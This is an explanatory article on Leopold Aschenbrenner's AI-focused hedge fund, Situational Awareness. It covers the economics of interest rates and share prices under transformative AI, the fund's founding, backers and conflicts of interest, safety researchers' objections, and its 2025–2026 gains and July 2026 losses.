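Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If ρ = 1% and θ = 1.5, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%, and growth of 10% gives 16%.

Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because their payments are fixed and new bonds pay more. An inflation-protected bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth about $55 today at a real rate of 2%, but less than $6 at 10%. Aschenbrenner saw "a serious chance" that real rates would exceed 10% before 2030, and thought an investor might be able to insure against this cheaply because nobody else expected it.

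Shares are harder to predict, since faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate, r, that investors use to discount them. If a company pays a dividend D that grows at the rate g, a simple formula gives a share price of D/(r − g). With growth of 2% and a real rate of 4%, the price is D/0.02, or 50D. With growth of 10% and a rate of 16%, it is D/0.06, or about 17D, a fall of two thirds. This is what Aschenbrenner meant when he said that the effect of interest rates would outweigh that of growth. He would therefore need to sell many of his shares before other investors reached the same conclusion.

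The result holds only if θ is greater than 1. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a price of D/(ρ + (θ − 1)g), so in that case faster growth increases the denominator and lowers the price. If θ is exactly 1, growth has no effect, and if θ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. The calculation also assumes that dividends grow no faster than the economy, so the stock prices of companies that captured an unusually large share of the gains from AI could still rise.

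Aschenbrenner told Patel that "some of our friends have a paper on this". He almost certainly meant *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), since a note on interest rates in the cluster essay names the same three economists. They argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected AI either to accelerate growth or to cause human extinction, because in both cases people would have less reason to save. In data from many countries, they found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

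The paper gives less support to Aschenbrenner's claim about shares, because Chow and colleagues call the effect on share prices ambiguous. Their estimates of θ average 0.53, which in the simple formula would make share prices rise with growth, but they put little weight on the exact number. They write the formula with σ = 1/θ, and one sentence in the paper reverses the condition for falling share prices. They add that shareholders in public companies could miss the gains if a private company develops the technology or a government seizes the profits.

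In an earlier version on the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had argued that, given the low long-term real rates of 2022, either markets were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or markets were wrong and investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. They considered market efficiency a reasonable starting assumption, but Aschenbrenner thought markets were wrong.

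*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields unexpectedly fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of a forecasting site expected AGI sooner. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

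If the simple theory is right, investors took these releases as a sign of slower growth or a lower chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that allow for faster growth. AI might enrich people who save most of their gains, for example, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of models whose weights anyone can download, and that the combined effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

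These results don't rule out a later rise in rates, and Aschenbrenner had put the bet against bonds last in his sequence. But an investor who made that bet whenever AI seemed to be advancing faster would often have lost money at first.

### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that many investors in the dot-com boom had been right about the internet and still lost money because they bought and sold at the wrong times. Aschenbrenner agreed that timing was critical, and said that "not blowing up is task number one and two". The firm had to be able to survive a few wrong calls, for example if AI progress stalled for a year for lack of training data or revenue arrived later than expected. It also had to control its overall risk, because such a turbulent period would bring unforeseen events. The firm would bet on AGI and superintelligence before the end of the decade, and he said that it would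 not "do that well" if that thesis was wrong.

Patel also doubted that investments would keep their value in such a world, and asked whether his brokerage account would mean anything if the economy grew by 50% a year. Aschenbrenner replied that such growth would come late in the sequence and that he thought governments would still respect property rights, but he gave no reason for thinking so. Patel then compared him to someone who owned farmland before the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner said the landowner should sell and invest in the new industries. This did not answer Patel's other point, that even the owner of the steam engine captured only a small part of the benefits.

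Finally, Patel asked why AGI was not already priced in, given that professional analysts could study the same trends. Aschenbrenner said that as an economist he used to believe in efficient markets, the theory that prices already reflect what investors can know, but had come to think that small groups of smart people, such as those in San Francisco, could see some things earlier. As evidence, he said a similar group had seen Covid coming and profited by betting against the market. This is a single case chosen after the fact, and it does not show how often such groups are wrong.

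A footnote in the cluster essay is a better test because it gives a number and a date. Analysts were forecasting Nvidia revenue of about $120 billion to $130 billion for 2025, and Aschenbrenner wrote that it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia passed that figure in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. He had understood the demand for AI chips better than the analysts, but this forecast does not test his prediction of AGI by 2027 or his expectations for interest rates.

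## From announcement to working fund, and the dispute over the double launch

The firm received its first outside money about five months after Patel's announcement. Published accounts give different starting dates because they are based on different steps in the process, and because the name covers two legal entities. Situational Awareness LP, the management firm, decides what to buy. Investors put their money into a separate partnership, Situational Awareness Partners LP.

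### When the fund began

| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | The management firm becomes a legal entity in Delaware | Legal creation |
| 4 June 2024 | Patel announces the firm and its four backers | Public launch |
| 23 September 2024 | The fund files its first notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Formal offering to investors |
| 1 November 2024 | The fund sells its first stakes | Start of the fund's accounts |
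| 11 February 2025 | The management firm sends in its first list of US holdings | First public view of the portfolio |

The May date comes from the blogger kiankyars (2026), who found it in Bloomberg's register of legal entities while reconstructing the firm's history from public records. The register also lists a change of legal form on 4 October 2024, so the firm may not have begun as a limited partnership.

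Situational Awareness's website gives September 2024 as the firm's founding date. That month it filed its first Form D, the notice that US funds send to the SEC when they sell stakes privately, but it had not yet sold any. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) billed Aschenbrenner as the firm's founder for a talk on 30 September. In a later version of the form, Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025) dated the first sale to 1 November, and the fund's first audit also starts from that date. November is therefore the best date for the start of the working fund.

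Situational Awareness LP's first list of holdings, its *Form 13F-HR* (2025), covers the end of 2024. It had six stocks worth $254.8 million, by kiankyars's count: a chip designer, three power producers and two makers of cooling and electrical equipment. Aschenbrenner was buying the kinds of suppliers in which he had predicted shortages in the essays. FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* dates the firm's registration as an investment adviser to 24 February 2025.

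### The money and the people

Goldman names the same four backers as Patel but gives no amount. The Swiss investment firm Syz Group puts the initial capital at about $225 million on its blog. Valyu (2026) attributes that whole sum to the Collison brothers, which is doubtful, since Friedman and Gross had also committed money. The sum itself is plausible, because the Wall Street Journal wrote of "a few hundred million dollars" at launch, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026), and the fund's first list of holdings is about the right size. The fund's filings give the number of investors but not their names, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

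The minimum investment was $5 million. By the end of December 2025 the main fund had raised $1.03 billion from 66 investors, and by March 2026 it had raised $1.76 billion from 93. A spokesperson told Goldman that the investors included West Coast founders, family offices, institutions and endowments.

Carl Shulman became director of research. He was a well-known AI forecaster and AI governance researcher who had once worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. According to the management firm's March 2026 filing, Aschenbrenner owns between 50% and 75% of the firm, Shulman between 25% and 50%, and Nicholas Gross-Whitaker, the chief operating officer, between 5% and 10%. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, put in his own money and became an adviser.

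### Whether he prepared the fund at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner had a company within weeks of losing his job, and four backers by about the end of May. This speed led some former colleagues to suspect that he had started earlier.

Aschenbrenner would not have needed to start planning the fund before his dismissal. Setting up a Delaware company takes little time, he already knew at least two of the backers, and he had previewed the themes of the essays in his talk to OpenAI's staff. But for the same reasons, he could also have planned a fund while still employed, so these facts fit both versions. The May record shows only that preparation had begun by then. No public document shows when he first discussed a fund with anyone.

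The best evidence in his favor is OpenAI's investigation. By his account, the company went through all his digital files, and none of the charges he recounts concerned a fund. OpenAI's public statement doesn't mention one either. If investigators had found a business plan on his work account, OpenAI would have had a much simpler reason to dismiss him than a disputed Google Doc. He could have kept his plans elsewhere. His first messages to the four backers about a firm, or his lawyers' first bill, would probably show when he started planning the fund.

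Even if the answer is yes, that would not show that he did anything wrong, since employees often talk to friends about what they might do next. It would be more serious if he had used OpenAI's time or confidential information, or had solicited investors in breach of his contract, but nobody has produced evidence that he did any of these things.

### Whether a financial stake makes a forecast more credible

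Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at Anthropic, described the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change". Investors listen to people who risk money on their opinions, so a fund would give Aschenbrenner a voice in finance that he would lack as an essayist. The spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund. That would be foolish if he privately thought AGI was decades away.

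This is good evidence that he means what he writes, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere investors often lose money. The people who run the fund and their associates owned about 4% of it in March 2026, so outsiders would bear nearly all of any loss. The general partner, which Aschenbrenner manages, takes a share of the profits. The fund has not published its rate, but at 20%, a common rate in the industry, a $1 billion fund that doubled would pay the general partner $200 million. If the fund halved, the general partner would get no share of profits but would not have to cover the investors' losses.

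Duncan argued instead that Aschenbrenner and Shulman know more about AI than other investors do. He compared them to the few who saw the subprime mortgage collapse coming. His example was January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and AI stocks fell sharply. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, thought the market had overreacted, and bought. Technical knowledge seems to have helped there. Duncan had money in the fund and advised it, but he told Goldman that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

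In the same episode, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." By 2026 investors were studying his filings to copy him, according to The Free Press (2026). A forecaster with such a following can raise the price of what he owns by publishing an optimistic forecast, whether or not it's true. But his essays gave dates and quantities, so readers can check them against events without relying on his sincerity.

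Aschenbrenner's financial stake probably did not create his views, since he already held them at OpenAI. But it does make them harder to abandon, because if he decided that AGI was further off, he would have to tell investors that the reason for the fund had weakened.

### The objections from AI safety researchers

Many people who worry about AI causing human extinction thought Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. "They basically think he sold out," a former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman. Another former OpenAI researcher said that Aschenbrenner either no longer thinks the danger is a big deal or is "arguably being disingenuous".

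A third possibility is that he thinks AI is dangerous and will arrive soon whether or not he invests, in which case money and influence could help him make it safer. He had already argued for faster growth in an undergraduate paper, so his tolerance for speed predates his financial interest in it. Some safety researchers agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had brought them to more people.

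A former strategist in the effective altruism movement objected that the fund was large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital" to the AI industry. The strength of this objection depends on what the fund buys. When it buys shares on an exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Money spent on new shares bought directly from a company goes to the company, which can use it for chips and buildings. The objection therefore grew stronger as the fund moved into private investments, although it is not clear how much of that money went to the companies.

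Others objected to the essays' picture of a contest between the United States and China. The strategist feared that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", since each side speeds up out of fear of the other, leaving less time for safety. Aaronson, who admired the essays, worried that people in Washington who wanted to accelerate regardless of the consequences would use them, even if Aschenbrenner did not share that aim. A race would also raise spending on the chips and power plants the fund invests in.

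Aschenbrenner can answer the charge that he stressed China for money by pointing to his 2023 security memo, which predates the fund. But Aaronson's point is about the essays' effect on policy, which does not depend on whether Aschenbrenner was sincere.

### Whether the backers pull the firm away from caution

Friedman and Gross later took senior AI jobs at Meta, and the Collisons run a company that would benefit from a boom in online business. None of them seems to have had the power to dictate what Aschenbrenner says. He, Shulman and Gross-Whitaker own most or all of the management firm, and there is no public evidence that a backer asked him to soften a warning.

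The portfolio is a more likely source of pressure. On its website, the firm says it "seeks to be aligned with AI growth" and is "cognizant of AI-related risk factors". A pause in training large models, or strict limits on data centres, would cut the value of most of the assets it is known to have owned. The fund can bet on falling prices, so it could in principle profit from a slowdown, but would have to change its portfolio first.

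Aschenbrenner had wanted the firm to make him independent of the laboratories. By November 2026 it had a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund managed a little over $10 billion, so close to half of it depended on Anthropic. This gives him a strong reason to want Anthropic to do well, even though he no longer works for a laboratory.

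Aschenbrenner's public record since the launch offers little evidence of whether the fund's financial interests now determine his positions. He wrote the essays before the fund owned anything, and by April 2026 kiankyars had found no public letters or memos from the fund. He was talking privately to chief executives and policymakers, but outsiders cannot tell whether he urged caution. If he publicly backed a measure that would cost the fund a lot of money, that would be good evidence that its interests did not determine his positions.

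### The fund's results, 2025 to 2026

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. Its largest disclosed positions included options to buy 20 million Intel shares, which rose in value after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. Aschenbrenner, who had eight employees, reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026 and asked investors for more money, according to The Decoder.

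In the second half of July, most of the AI stocks he favoured fell by more than 30%, while the software companies he had bet against rose by about as much. The fund had borrowed heavily, and its lenders demanded more security for their loans. The fund sold most of its public portfolio, which CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check* valued at roughly $16 billion, to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel at a discount. Sen and Saini (2026) report that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. These figures are consistent because $100 invested in January had grown to $539 by the end of June, and a 67% loss reduced that to $178. The same loss reduced $100 invested on 1 July to $33.

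Reports of the fund's size conflict because they measure different things. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) said in March 2026 that it managed more than $1.5 billion, close to what investors had paid in. That month the firm reported $9.3 billion to the SEC, before subtracting debts. CNBC put the peak at $45 billion and what remained at about $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. That is a fall of 78%, which does not match a 67% loss. If $10 billion remained after a 67% loss, the investors' own money had peaked at about $30 billion, and the $45 billion probably included assets bought with loans. Investors would then have lost about $20 billion, well below the $35 billion reported in The Free Press.

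Borrowing explains much of the damage. Suppose a fund with $100 of investors' money owns $150 of shares and has bet $75 against others. If the shares it owns fall 30% and the ones it bet against rise 30%, it loses $67.50. A fund that had only bought $100 of the falling shares would lose $30. (Situational Awareness's real proportions are not public.) The firm's fame added to the losses. Aschenbrenner told investors that traders had moved against stocks publicly associated with the fund, and compared this to a bank run.

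Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to stake on a bet so that money grows fastest in the long run. At even odds, a gambler who wins with probability p should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of his money on each bet. If he wins 60% of the time, he should stake 20%, and after six wins and four losses $100 becomes 100 × 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about $122. If he wrongly believes he wins 80% of the time, he stakes 60%, and the same results leave him with 100 × 1.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about $43.

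Aschenbrenner's forecast could be sound even though his bets were too large. Two weeks of falling prices reflect what investors would pay for AI shares in July 2026 and are very little evidence about whether AGI will come by 2027. The earlier profits are weak evidence too, because heavy spending on AI infrastructure could happen even if AGI doesn't arrive on his schedule. The loss is much better evidence about how well he managed risk. He had told Patel that not blowing up was his first priority, and in July he wrote to investors that the fund had come closer to permanent losses "than is acceptable to us". One former OpenAI colleague had told Goldman in 2025 that he would not invest with someone so young without "really strong governance in place".

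In August the SEC subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading, Fortune (2026) reported, though this does not mean the regulator suspects the fund of wrongdoing. By then the fund was investing again. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a new $400 million bet only a week after the sale to Citadel. At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company whose stock fell 58% in October. If the fund kept all its shares, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of its assets, but its filings do not show whether it kept them.

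By mid-November Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch, with new borrowing and perhaps new money in 2027. His letter of 24 November was more guarded, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The fund was looking for a chief risk officer and taking no new money for now, though it might one day borrow again at lower levels. It was up 88.5% for the year through September. He promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," and told them to expect superintelligence in 2028.
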